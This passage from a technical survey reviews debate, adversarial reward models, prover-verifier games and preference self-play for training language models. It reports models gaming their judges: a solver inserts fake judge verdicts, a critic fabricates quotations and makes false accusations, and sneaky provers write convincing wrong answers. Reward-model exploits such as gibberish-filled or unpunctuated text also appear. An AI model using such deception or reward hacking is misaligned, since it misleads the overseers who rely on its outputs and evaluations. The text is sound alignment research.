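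Finally, errors must stay rare during deployment. Under the sketch, developers would keep training the agent throughout, with a debate about every answer and action. Suppose that a single bad decision causes a loss of at most ρ and that developers retrain the agent after every k decisions. If the training objective is perfect, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, is on the order of ρk√T, so the average loss per decision falls in proportion to 1/√T. This helps only if the company can tolerate the worst single decision, which is why the agent works in a sealed data centre. This step rests on the bound, which assumes a perfect objective, but in a debate the objective is whatever the judge rewards.

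### Adding a critic to the reward

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first debate training that made a judge more accurate. Their debaters argued about two-choice questions on a text that the judge couldn't see, and half the time a debater had to defend the wrong answer. A debater trained this way can learn to argue better but not to give better answers. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind let the first debater choose its own answer and measured whether the answers improved.

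In their game, Alice solves a competition mathematics problem and Bob criticises her solution. Both players are the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with different prompts, and each can reason privately before writing. The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays the same throughout training. It reads the exchange and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The researchers know the correct answers but use them only to measure results. Working alone, the judge solves about 67% of the held-out problems. Alice starts slightly below that level and soon passes it, so the set-up resembles an older model supervising a newer one.

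For comparison, Kenton and colleagues also trained Alice without Bob, and trained her with the correct answers as the reward.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy | Judge's reliability during training | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Falls steadily | Falls |
| Judge, after reading Bob's critique | 74.7% | Stays stable for much longer | Holds |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | No judge | Levels off |

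The measure of reliability is the Matthews correlation coefficient between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. A judge can't raise it by accepting everything, even when most solutions are correct.

Bob's critiques closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers, a gain of only two percentage points. This result comes from three runs without Bob, four with him and one with correct answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they note that this is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider what happens after the peak more important. On a task without known answers, a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so a method that holds its peak is more useful than one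 that has to be stopped at the right moment.

Without Bob, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. These comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob present, Alice did not develop these habits, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

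Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. Bob now invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question, and the judge often believed him. When Alice was given a rebuttal, her accuracy returned almost to its level with the stronger judge, where a rebuttal had made no difference.

### What the word limit does to the game

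These results depended on two adjustments. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of its single-player value to keep training stable, and penalised Bob for critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that Alice's accuracy collapsed in those runs. They attribute Bob's advantage to moving second, since he can fit his critique to Alice's solution, while she has to write a solution that withstands any critique.

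A short calculation shows why Bob's dominance is a problem for the equilibrium. Let a be the probability that the judge accepts a correct solution after reading the critique, and b the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If Alice answers a fraction q of the problems correctly, her average reward is

qa + (1 − q)b = b + q(a − b).

Alice's incentive to be right is therefore the gap a − b, regardless of how often she wins overall. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.3, an Alice who could solve every problem loses 0.01 by getting 1.7% of them wrong. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.05, she loses the same amount by getting 6.7% wrong.

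Suppose Bob has a style of critique that holds every possible Alice to an average reward of at most 0.01. Then neither player can gain more than 0.01 by changing only their own policy, so *any* Alice, including one who is always wrong, forms a 0.01-equilibrium with this Bob. The preliminary runs suggest that the game without a limit has equilibria about as uninformative as those of a debate whose judge tosses a coin. They don't prove that such a style of critique exists, since a better Alice might have learned to withstand Bob.

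The stable results therefore come from a different game, which is no longer exactly constant-sum because it has a penalty that applies only to Bob. Training went similarly with all three limits, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Another drawback of the limit is that some real errors take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and protocols, debaters will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. On a task without known answers, a developer could see that Bob was winning too often, but could not directly check whether a given limit had made the judge reliable again.

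Even in the game with a limit, the evidence for convergence is local. Kenton and colleagues matched each version of Alice against versions of Bob from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. Alice stopped improving against these nearby opponents after about 40% of training and Bob after about 25%, with no clear sign of cycling. This is the kind of evidence the safety case needs for a local equilibrium, but it doesn't show that a very different Bob would also fail to do better against Alice.

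Bob may well have had room to improve. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded him only for classifying solutions as right or wrong, he learned to do this well and could often tell when Alice had made a mistake. When they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may change its verdict too rarely.

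Bob did not become honest either. When his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, he often conceded early in training. By the end he rarely did, and he behaved just like a Bob prompted to make the strongest case against Alice. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this because they keep only Alice's first answer at deployment and discard the rest of the debate. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. The original hope for debate was that both players would tell the truth at equilibrium. Brown-Cohen and Kenton claim only that Alice does best by being right, even against an opponent who argues without regard for the truth.

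### When the critic exploits the judge and accuracy still rises

In a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues contrast with their own, the critic did learn to exploit the judge. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, and a weaker model judged their debates about competition mathematics. The critic learned to harshly condemn every solution. When it had two turns, it learned to call the solution correct in the first and attack it in the last, when Alice could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but Alice's accuracy kept rising.

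The formula for Alice's reward explains how both can happen. Harsh critiques lower a and b together, but Alice still earns more by being right as long as a stays above b. A training method that compares several answers to the same question, as this one did, can detect a small gap between a and b even when most answers lose. The outcome is fragile because each improvement in the critic's rhetoric can narrow the gap.

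Kenton and colleagues point to differences in design. The Qwen model could already solve most problems in its dataset, and its judge could already classify most solutions. They think this is why the experimenters limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which made the task harder. Some of the rise in accuracy may therefore come from the model learning to work within that limit. The Gemini model had more to learn because its problems were harder, and its training adjusted all of its weights. Its critic also had a strict word limit.

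Neither experiment shows how much the critic's training contributes. The research group Arcadia Alignment studied this in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) by selecting among samples instead of training. For each of 28 programming, puzzle and formal proof questions, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. The group found the critiques that most lowered the judge's score for each solution, then favoured the solutions that scored best despite them. This is a small Stackelberg game with Alice as the leader, and it is easy to solve because the full table of payoffs is available.

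On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised Alice's win rate but lowered her accuracy. Adding a critique reversed the drop, but choosing the most damaging critiques gave no measurable improvement over ordinary ones. Arcadia Alignment does not treat this last result as settled, because its estimates became noisier as the selection grew stricter. Rebuttals helped with programming and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

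Kenton and colleagues came to the opposite view. In their preliminary runs, a critic that did not train alongside Alice gave results similar to or worse than having no critic. The two findings are compatible if a fixed critic is good enough until Alice learns to get past it. Picking the best of 10 or 20 samples only finds tactics the model already uses occasionally, while a long training run can produce new ones.

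### How much a critic helps the judge

Other experiments leave the debaters untrained and measure the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a stronger model proposed answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and a weaker model from the same family judged them. In *consultancy*, only the proposer argued for its answer, while in debate a critic also gave its view. Debate improved the judge's score by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and had no effect for the other two. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. With a simpler prompt, one of the three gains fell to 7 points.

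A June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, also reports *balanced accuracy*, the average of the judge's accuracy on correct answers and on wrong ones. In the notation above, this is (1 + a − b)/2. The three pairs that benefited gained between 13 and 14 points, so the gap a − b grew by 26 to 28 points. For these pairs, a critic greatly increased the reward for being right, at least before any training.

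The update adds three pairs on mathematics, and debate improved on consultancy for two of them. For one of these two, the judge scored 0.746 after a debate and 0.750 when it saw only the proposed solution, so the critic only undid the harm of letting the proposer argue unopposed.

In the original study, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. Where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critique instead of testing it. One judge checked the solution itself in 67–82% of reviewed cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. These conditions are still a hypothesis because they are based on only five pairs.

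Even the successful judges relied heavily on the critic. In one pair, the judge's recall, the share of cases of a given kind that it identified, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong, though the questions that critics get wrong are probably also harder. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer, so it had no incentive to mislead the judge. Copying such a critic makes sense, but a critic trained to win could exploit a judge that does this.

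*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human judges with AI judges. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for assigned true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. The experiments involved 507 people in total, about half of whom started with a false belief about the general topic. In the basic debate condition, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a large gain that still left it not far above chance. Consultancy did not improve accuracy.

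AI judges varied much more. When they were not given false beliefs beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that drop was not statistically significant. The models that started high had little left to learn from a debate, so the comparison doesn't show that people are better judges in general.

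Rhetoric also sways human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) showed 369 people debates about detective stories and asked them to name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an emphasis on early impressions. These tactics moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. No tactic had a statistically significant effect by itself. The researchers used only manipulations that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so an arbitrary rhetorical trick would probably have a smaller effect.

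In each of these debates, only one side used the tactics. If both debaters were trained, both would have reason to use them, and in a symmetric debate the effects might cancel. The equilibrium would then still favour the truth, but a debater who declined to manipulate would be at a disadvantage. In a game like Alice and Bob's, where the players have different roles, the effects may not cancel.

### A flawed judge moves the equilibrium

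Random mistakes by the judge slow training but tend to average out, whereas a systematic mistake changes which strategy is best. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, but 95% of all solutions that contain a fake verdict in the judge's own style. Until Alice discovers fake verdicts, a correct solution earns her 0.4 more reward on average than a wrong one, so training makes her more accurate. Once she uses them every time, correct and wrong solutions earn the same reward, and training no longer keeps her accurate. A developer who stops early therefore gets a more accurate Alice than one who trains her to her best response. Kenton and colleagues' runs without Bob followed this course, with reward still climbing while accuracy fell.

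Such exploits can also carry over to new problems better than skill does. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, Alice's reward from the judge generalized better than her mathematics did. They suggest this is because a judge's weakness may be the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific to each one.

A critic can remove a bad equilibrium by pointing out the fake verdict, but only if the judge listens. The critic can also exploit the same judge. Adding more judges doesn't help much if they share a flaw. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, panels of seven AI judges were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. On panels made up of copies of one model, the only judge with the right answer gave it up in 26% of cases, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it in 18%. For people, weighting votes by confidence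 raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

This also limits how much better training can strengthen the safety case. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* notes that more exploration doesn't necessarily lead to better outcomes if the reward is bad. Thorough exploration will lead Alice to find and use the fake verdict, which she might otherwise have missed.

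## Reward models and verifiers trained against the policy

In the debate experiments, the judge stayed fixed while the debaters learned to exploit it. Developers can instead keep training the model that sets the payoffs, which makes it a player too. Researchers call several games of this kind "adversarial", but that model is trained for a different objective in each, so their equilibria mean different things.

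| Game | Aim of the scoring model | Data it must fit | Policy at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Tell the policy's outputs from demonstrations | Demonstrations | Reproduces the demonstrations, including their mistakes |
| Pessimism | Give the policy the lowest score the data allow | Human comparisons | Has the best worst-case average score |
| Attack and repair | Give low scores to outputs designed to fool it | Human comparisons and past attacks | Can't find further outputs that fool the scoring model |
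| Prover and verifier | Accept right answers and reject wrong ones | Known correct answers | Supports its right answers with proofs the verifier can check |

### Imitating demonstrations

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, train a policy to copy an expert. In their method, GAIL, a discriminator D estimates the probability that an action came from the expert and not from the policy. The discriminator maximises the following payoff, and the policy minimises it:

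E_expert[log D] + E_policy[log(1 − D)] − λH

Here E is an average over the expert's or the policy's actions, H is the policy's entropy (a measure of its randomness), and λ sets the size of the entropy bonus.

Against a fixed policy, the best D for each action is the expert's frequency divided by the sum of the expert's and the policy's frequencies. In a task with many steps, these frequencies count how often the expert or the policy reaches a situation and takes that action there, with less weight on later steps. With the best D, the first two terms measure the difference between the two sets of frequencies and are smallest when the sets match. Without the entropy bonus, the policy at equilibrium behaves exactly like the expert, and D outputs one half everywhere.

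The policy therefore ends up no better than the demonstrations. Suppose the experts answered a question correctly 90% of the time, and the policy always answers it correctly. The best discriminator assigns a 100% probability that a wrong answer came from an expert, but only 47% (0.9/1.9) for a correct one. Wrong answers earn more reward, so training pushes the policy to make mistakes until it is also wrong 10% of the time.

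The main condition for a minimax theorem in this game is that nothing restricts the available reward functions. The max and the min can then trade places, according to *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026). *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that searching for a reward function that accounts for the expert's behaviour is the dual of matching that behaviour, so both lead to the same policy. A discriminator of limited size restricts the reward functions, so the policy only has to match what that discriminator can detect. Arora and colleagues found the same weakness in GANs.

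Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) applies the idea to language models without a separate discriminator. In each round, the previous version of the model answers prompts for which the dataset has human responses. Developers then train a new version to assign higher probability to the human responses than the previous version did, and lower probability to the previous version's responses. Once the two sets of responses have the same distribution, the model stops changing. A model that already wrote better than the people in the dataset would get worse.

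### The worst reward model that fits the data

Pessimistic methods, such as Xu and colleagues' game, train the policy to maximise its worst average score over all reward models that fit a dataset of response comparisons reasonably well. Because these methods learn from comparisons, the policy can improve on the responses in the dataset.

Suppose the data leave two candidate reward models, and the policy can write one of three responses.

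| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average of the two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Response B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Response C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A or B, by coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the policy has to pick a single response, its best choice is C, which guarantees a score of 0.4. Tossing a fair coin between A and B guarantees an expected score of 0.5. No policy can guarantee more, because no response averages above 0.5 across the two models.

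Whether the order of moves matters depends on which reward models are allowed. If the policy commits first, it can guarantee a reward of 0.5. If the reward model commits first and must be model 1 or model 2, the policy responds with A or B and gets 1. Allowing weighted averages of the two models makes the set of reward models convex and removes this difference, because the even average gives every policy at most 0.5.

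Finding the worst reward model doesn't by itself give a safe policy. Always writing A is also a best response to the even average of the reward models, but it guarantees nothing, since model 1 may be wrong. A penalty for drifting from a reference policy solves this by making the best response unique. Suppose the reference policy writes each response a third of the time, and the penalty is 0.1 times the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The best response writes A and B 42% of the time each and C 16% of the time, which guarantees an average score of 0.48.

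All these guarantees are about averages. Whichever model is right, a person who asks once and gets A or B by coin toss has a 50% chance of a worthless answer. If a score of 0 stands for dangerous medical advice, C may be the better policy, although its guarantee is lower. A developer who wants a guarantee for every response has to score each one by its worst case, which is 0 for A and B and 0.4 for C.

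The guarantee also assumes that one of the candidate models is right. If a fourth response scored 0.9 under both models but was worthless, the pessimistic policy would write it every time.

### Replacing one player with a formula

Gradient training may cycle when both players learn, but some pessimistic games avoid this because a formula gives one player's best response. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, do this for the policy. Their game is

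max over policies, min over reward models r: η · (E[r(a) − r(a₀)] − β · KL) + L(r)

Here a is the policy's response, a₀ is a response from a baseline, and L(r) is the loss for mispredicting human comparisons. The weights η and β set the strength of the pessimism and the drift penalty, respectively. The objective includes a baseline because comparisons only provide information about differences between scores.

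Liu and colleagues turn this game into an ordinary training loss in four steps.

1. **Swap the max and the min.** This is valid if the set of reward models is compact and the payoff is *convex-like*. That means that for any two reward models and any weighting of them, some third model gives every policy at most the weighted average of their two payoffs. Any convex set of reward models meets this condition. The policy must be free to use any distribution over the responses that the reference model can produce.
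2. **Solve for the policy.** For a fixed r, the best policy gives response a the probability π(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β)/Z, where π_ref is the reference model and Z makes the probabilities add up to one.
3. **Express the reward through the policy.** Rearranging gives r(a) = β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + β log Z.
4. **Substitute.** The terms in Z cancel. Apart from a constant, what remains is L, now written in terms of the policy, plus −ηβ · log π(a₀).

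The first part is the loss of *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a common method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The second is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating the baseline's responses. Adding this supervised loss to DPO is therefore equivalent to playing against a pessimistic reward model, even though training has only one player.

A small example shows what the supervised term adds. Suppose the data contain a single comparison, in which a person preferred response *a* to response *b*. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities, so it is lowest when *b* has probability zero, however small the probability of *a*. A policy that produces *a* half the time and an unrelated, worthless response *c* the other half therefore has the lowest possible loss. If the baseline is the preferred response, the supervised term raises the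 probability of *a* to 1.

The proof, like Sion's theorem, does not carry over directly to networks of a fixed size. Liu and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall against any competitor shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons, as long as the data cover the kinds of responses the competitor produces. But the constant of proportionality grows exponentially with the range of the scores. With scores from 0 to 5, guaranteeing a shortfall below 0.5 takes about three billion comparisons, even if the terms for coverage and for the complexity of the reward models are both 1.

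In experiments on two series of models with about seven billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred the new method's responses to DPO's in 56% and 54% of 150 comparisons. With samples that small, the differences could be due to chance. The method also scored higher on two public benchmarks, but in one series the length-adjusted scores on AlpacaEval 2.0 differed by only 0.1 percentage points (15.5% against 15.4%).

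Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, solve for the reward model instead. A reward model's last layer multiplies a list of features of the response by a list of weights. Their method, AdvPO, keeps the features fixed and lets the adversary choose any weights within a certain distance of the trained ones. The distance is defined so that the adversary can change a weight more when its feature rarely varies in the comparison data.

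Let g be the average features of the policy's responses minus those of a set of reference responses, such as good human answers. The policy's worst-case margin over the reference responses is then

φ · g − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g)

where φ is the list of trained weights, b is the adversary's budget, and M summarises the features in the comparison data. The policy maximises this margin minus the usual drift penalty.

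Earlier methods subtracted a penalty for uncertainty from each response's score. AdvPO averages the features before penalizing uncertainty, so uncertainties in opposite directions can cancel. In the two-model example, the uncertainties of A and B are exactly opposite. A penalty on each response would rule out both, while AdvPO would accept the coin toss. Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is less pessimistic than the earlier methods and present this as an advantage, but the tradeoff is that its guarantee covers only the average response.

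In the paper's tests, evaluators preferred AdvPO's summaries of online posts to those of a policy trained with standard PPO in 75% of cases, and preferred PPO's in 18%. On a set of assistant dialogues, the figures were 31% and 20%, with the rest ties. Part of the gain on summaries came from the reference responses, since AdvPO's lead fell to 55% against 39% when PPO used them too. The proof that the adversary's range contains the true reward assumes an infinitely wide network.

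### Attack and repair

Reward models can share blind spots, so some developers search for them directly. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025), an attacker policy learns to write responses that a target reward model scores high and a second reward model scores low. The method, Adv-RM, treats strong disagreement of this kind as a sign that the response is bad. If the target model's score R₁ is above the average for ordinary responses to the same prompt, the attacker earns R₁ − λR₂, where R₂ is the second model's score and λ is between 8 and 12. Otherwise it earns much less.

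For three leading reward models, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters, human judges rated the attacker's response worse than an ordinary one in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases, based on about 50 examples each. The flaws were simple. The first model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the second to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Model judges were less reliable than people, with Llama 405B confirming only 24% of the attacks on the second model.

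To repair the reward model, Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 preference pairs to its training data, each ranking a good ordinary response above an attack. They then retrain the model from scratch and attack it again. Like fictitious play, the method keeps old attacks in the data. After two rounds, the attacks stopped working.

In ordinary RLHF, policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps before they began to exploit it. In a simulation where a large reward model stood in for human preferences, the best policy was only slightly better than before. The main gain was more stable training. The full procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for standard RLHF.

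The same experiments weaken the case for penalising uncertainty everywhere. Disagreement between the two reward models had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary responses (−0.05), but a strong negative one among the attacker's responses (−0.70). Disagreement is useful for finding extreme failures, but penalising it routinely may mostly add noise.

A failed attack after two rounds is evidence of an equilibrium only against attackers trained this way, because the attacker isn't rewarded for finding bad responses that both models score highly. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks also made the final policy worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to the attacks' lack of variety.

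*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tests whether protection against one kind of attack carries over to others. The attacks make up to 512 rounds of edits to a response that people rejected, trying to make it outscore the one they preferred. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded on a three-billion-parameter reward model before and after training that combined several defences.

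| Attack | Standard training | Combined training |
|---|---|---|
| Simple edits to letters and words | 93% | 63% |
| Token swaps guided by the model's gradients | 95% | 65% |
| Plausible word swaps proposed by another model | 99% | 97% |

The defences included training on the first two kinds of attack but not on the third. The third attack's success rate barely changed, though the average number of steps it took rose from 49 to 83. Inserting an unrelated sentence into a preferred response raised its score in 2.3% of cases before the training and 0.03% after. Some defences gave no protection against this on their own. Tamber and colleagues warn that smaller search budgets can make a model look much more robust than it is.

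They then trained policies with eight billion parameters on both kinds of reward model. At the lighter of two drift penalties, a model judge preferred the policy from the moderately hardened reward model in 46% of comparisons and the other policy in 43%, a small but statistically significant difference. The policies from hardened reward models also stayed closer to the starting model. Both results are consistent with less reward hacking, but neither measures it directly.

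### Why the verifier has to commit first

In attack and repair, the scoring model judges responses without help from the policy. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies a game where the policy can help by supplying evidence. A *prover* receives a yes-or-no question and sends a message. A weaker but trusted *verifier* reads both and estimates the probability p that the answer is yes. The verifier is rewarded for accuracy, while the prover's payoff rises with p, whatever the correct answer is.

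A good verifier is *complete*, meaning some prover can always convince it that the answer is yes when it is, and *sound*, meaning no prover can convince it that the answer is yes when it isn't. Whether an equilibrium produces such a verifier depends on which player commits to a strategy first.

Suppose half the answers are yes, and the verifier can't work them out alone. If the prover commits to a strategy first, the verifier can learn how each kind of message relates to the truth. A prover that sends a valid proof for every yes would then also reveal every no, because those messages would lack a proof. The prover's loss is the average of −log p, where p is the verifier's probability of yes, so a confident no adds a large loss. If the messages carry no information, p is always 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If they move p to 0.9 in half the cases and to 0.1 in the other half, the loss rises to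 1.20. The prover therefore does best by sending uninformative messages, and the verifier learns to ignore them.

This argument depends on the logarithm in the prover's loss. If the loss were 1 − p instead, its average would be one half in both cases, and the prover would have no reason either to inform the verifier or to avoid informing it.

If the prover and verifier commit to their strategies at the same time, the game has a Nash equilibrium in which the prover sends valid proofs and the verifier checks them, but also one in which the prover sends noise and the verifier ignores it.

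The problem disappears if the verifier commits to a rule before either player sees the question. The verifier can then accept only valid proofs, and the prover's best response is to supply one whenever one exists. Anil and colleagues prove that every Stackelberg equilibrium of this game, with the verifier as leader, is sound and complete if the verifier's options include a sound and complete rule. If the verifier knew the question before choosing its rule, it could pick a rule that always gives the right answer to that question, and the prover's messages would again be irrelevant.

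One experiment by Anil and colleagues uses small images that contain a blue or a red plus sign. The verifier can inspect only part of an image, and the prover tells it where to look. A verifier can be accurate in training by relying on a quirk of the prover's messages, so they froze the trained verifier and kept optimising the prover. The verifier still rejected all false claims, and it rejected 99% when an optimiser adjusted the messages directly. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover rejected none.

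### Checkable answers from language models

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to school mathematics. One language model plays both a helpful and a sneaky prover, depending on its prompt. The helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, while the sneaky prover earns it for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier. In each round, a smaller verifier first uses the known answers to learn to tell earlier provers' correct solutions from their incorrect ones. The provers then train against this fixed verifier.

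Kirchner and colleagues prove that a Stackelberg equilibrium led by the verifier is complete and sound, where completeness here also requires the helpful prover to solve every problem. They assume that provers can be any function from problems to solutions. For neural networks, they say only that training can find an approximate local equilibrium.

The training also differs from the theorem's order of play, because each verifier learns from provers that have already committed. It can therefore learn to recognize their style instead of checking the mathematics. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that this happened under one reward scheme, where the two provers seemed to adopt distinct styles and the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. A scheme that worked better gave a flat penalty to every solution that the verifier found less convincing than average, even if the solution was right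 for the prover's role.

With this scheme, the sneaky prover needed more training steps in later rounds to find a convincing wrong solution. Robustness also depended on the verifier's size. When the verifier had about a hundredth of the prover's computing power, none of three kinds of attack succeeded within 8,000 steps after the first round. When it had a thousandth, two of the three kept succeeding until the fourth round. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes more easily.

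Human contractors with 45 seconds per solution also judged the helpful prover's work more accurately in later rounds. In a pilot study, Kirchner and colleagues dropped the two roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, as in attack and repair. Human judgments did not improve significantly, but the study had design flaws.

Training for checkability reduced accuracy. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid this by training a solver for correctness, freezing it, and then training a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form the verifier can check. The translator must keep the solver's answer, even if it is wrong. At equilibrium, the verifier accepts the translated solution if the answer is right and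 rejects it otherwise, so the equilibrium no longer requires every answer to be correct.

In Kim and Lee's experiment, the solver got 57.0% of test problems right, its translated solutions were correct on 56.9%, and a prover trained in the ordinary game got 22.3% right. They note that the ordinary prover couldn't reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the gap. They used small models and did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check.

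Both experiments relied on known correct answers to train the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model that learns to write checkable solutions to problems with known answers might also do so for problems without them, but they did not test this.

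## Self-play on human preferences

Most scoring models in the previous section give each response a single number, which ranks all responses from worst to best. A group's preferences don't always fit such a ranking. *Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF), by Munos and colleagues, therefore drops the score and trains the policy directly on comparisons.

Let P(y ≻ y′) be the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y′, as estimated by a preference model that takes both responses as input. The payoff to a policy π against π′ is its win rate P(π ≻ π′), the average of this probability over prompts and the two policies' responses. The game's value is one half, so a policy's exploitability is how far its worst win rate against any opponent falls below one half.

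### A cycle that no score can describe

Suppose there are three possible responses. People prefer 1 to 2 with probability 0.6, 2 to 3 with probability 0.7, and 3 to 1 with probability 0.8.

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Average against the other two | Probability at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 1/3 |
| Response 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 1/2 |
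| Response 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1/6 |

No score can agree with these majorities, because it would have to put response 1 above 2, 2 above 3 and 3 above 1. Standard RLHF fits a score anyway, usually with the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. If every pair appears equally often in the data, the fitted scores rank the responses by average win rate, so 2 and 3 tie and 1 comes last. The fitted model predicts that people prefer response 2 to response 1 in 60% of comparisons, when they actually prefer response 1 in 60%.

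The fitted scores also depend on which responses are in the dataset. Adding a near-copy of response 1 lowers the average win rate of response 2 to 0.50 and raises that of response 3 to 0.63. Response 3 now wins outright, although no one's preferences have changed. Munos and colleagues point out that an ideal preference model avoids this problem because it estimates each pair separately, though one trained on limited data may still depend on the sample.

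Responses 1, 2 and 3 win by margins of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 above one half, and these margins determine the equilibrium probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. Against an opponent who always writes response 1, the policy gains 0.3 when it writes response 3 and loses 0.1 when it writes response 2, so breaking even requires 0.3p₃ = 0.1p₂. Breaking even against response 2 requires 0.1p₁ = 0.2p₃. So p₂ = 3p₃ and p₁ = 2p₃, which gives (1/3, 1/2, 1/6). Response 1 has the worst average but still gets a third of the probability because it beats response 2, the most common response.

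No simpler policy does as well as the equilibrium. Always writing response 2 loses to response 1 60% of the time, always writing response 3 loses to response 2 70% of the time, and an even mix of 2 and 3 loses to response 2 60% of the time. Small changes in preferences also affect the equilibrium less than they affect a policy that maximises the fitted score. That policy must always write response 3 if P(1 ≻ 2) rises from 0.60 to 0.61, and always write response 2 if it falls to 0.59. The equilibrium probabilities move by less than two percentage points in both cases.

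Groups can have cyclic preferences even if every member is consistent. In the standard example, the Condorcet paradox, a third of people rank the responses 1, 2, 3, another third rank them 2, 3, 1, and the rest rank them 3, 1, 2. Two thirds then prefer 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. Anyone with a consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in the cycle, so if everyone were consistent, the three probabilities would add up to at most 2. In the table they add up to 2.1, so at least a tenth of the raters must have cyclic preferences themselves. Halving the margins over 0.5, which makes the probabilities 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65, gives the same equilibrium and doesn't require any such raters.

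If there are finitely many possible responses and the policies are unrestricted, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists for any preferences, including cyclic ones.

### From average play to final play

The simplest self-play algorithm raises the probability of each response according to how often it beats the current policy:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t))

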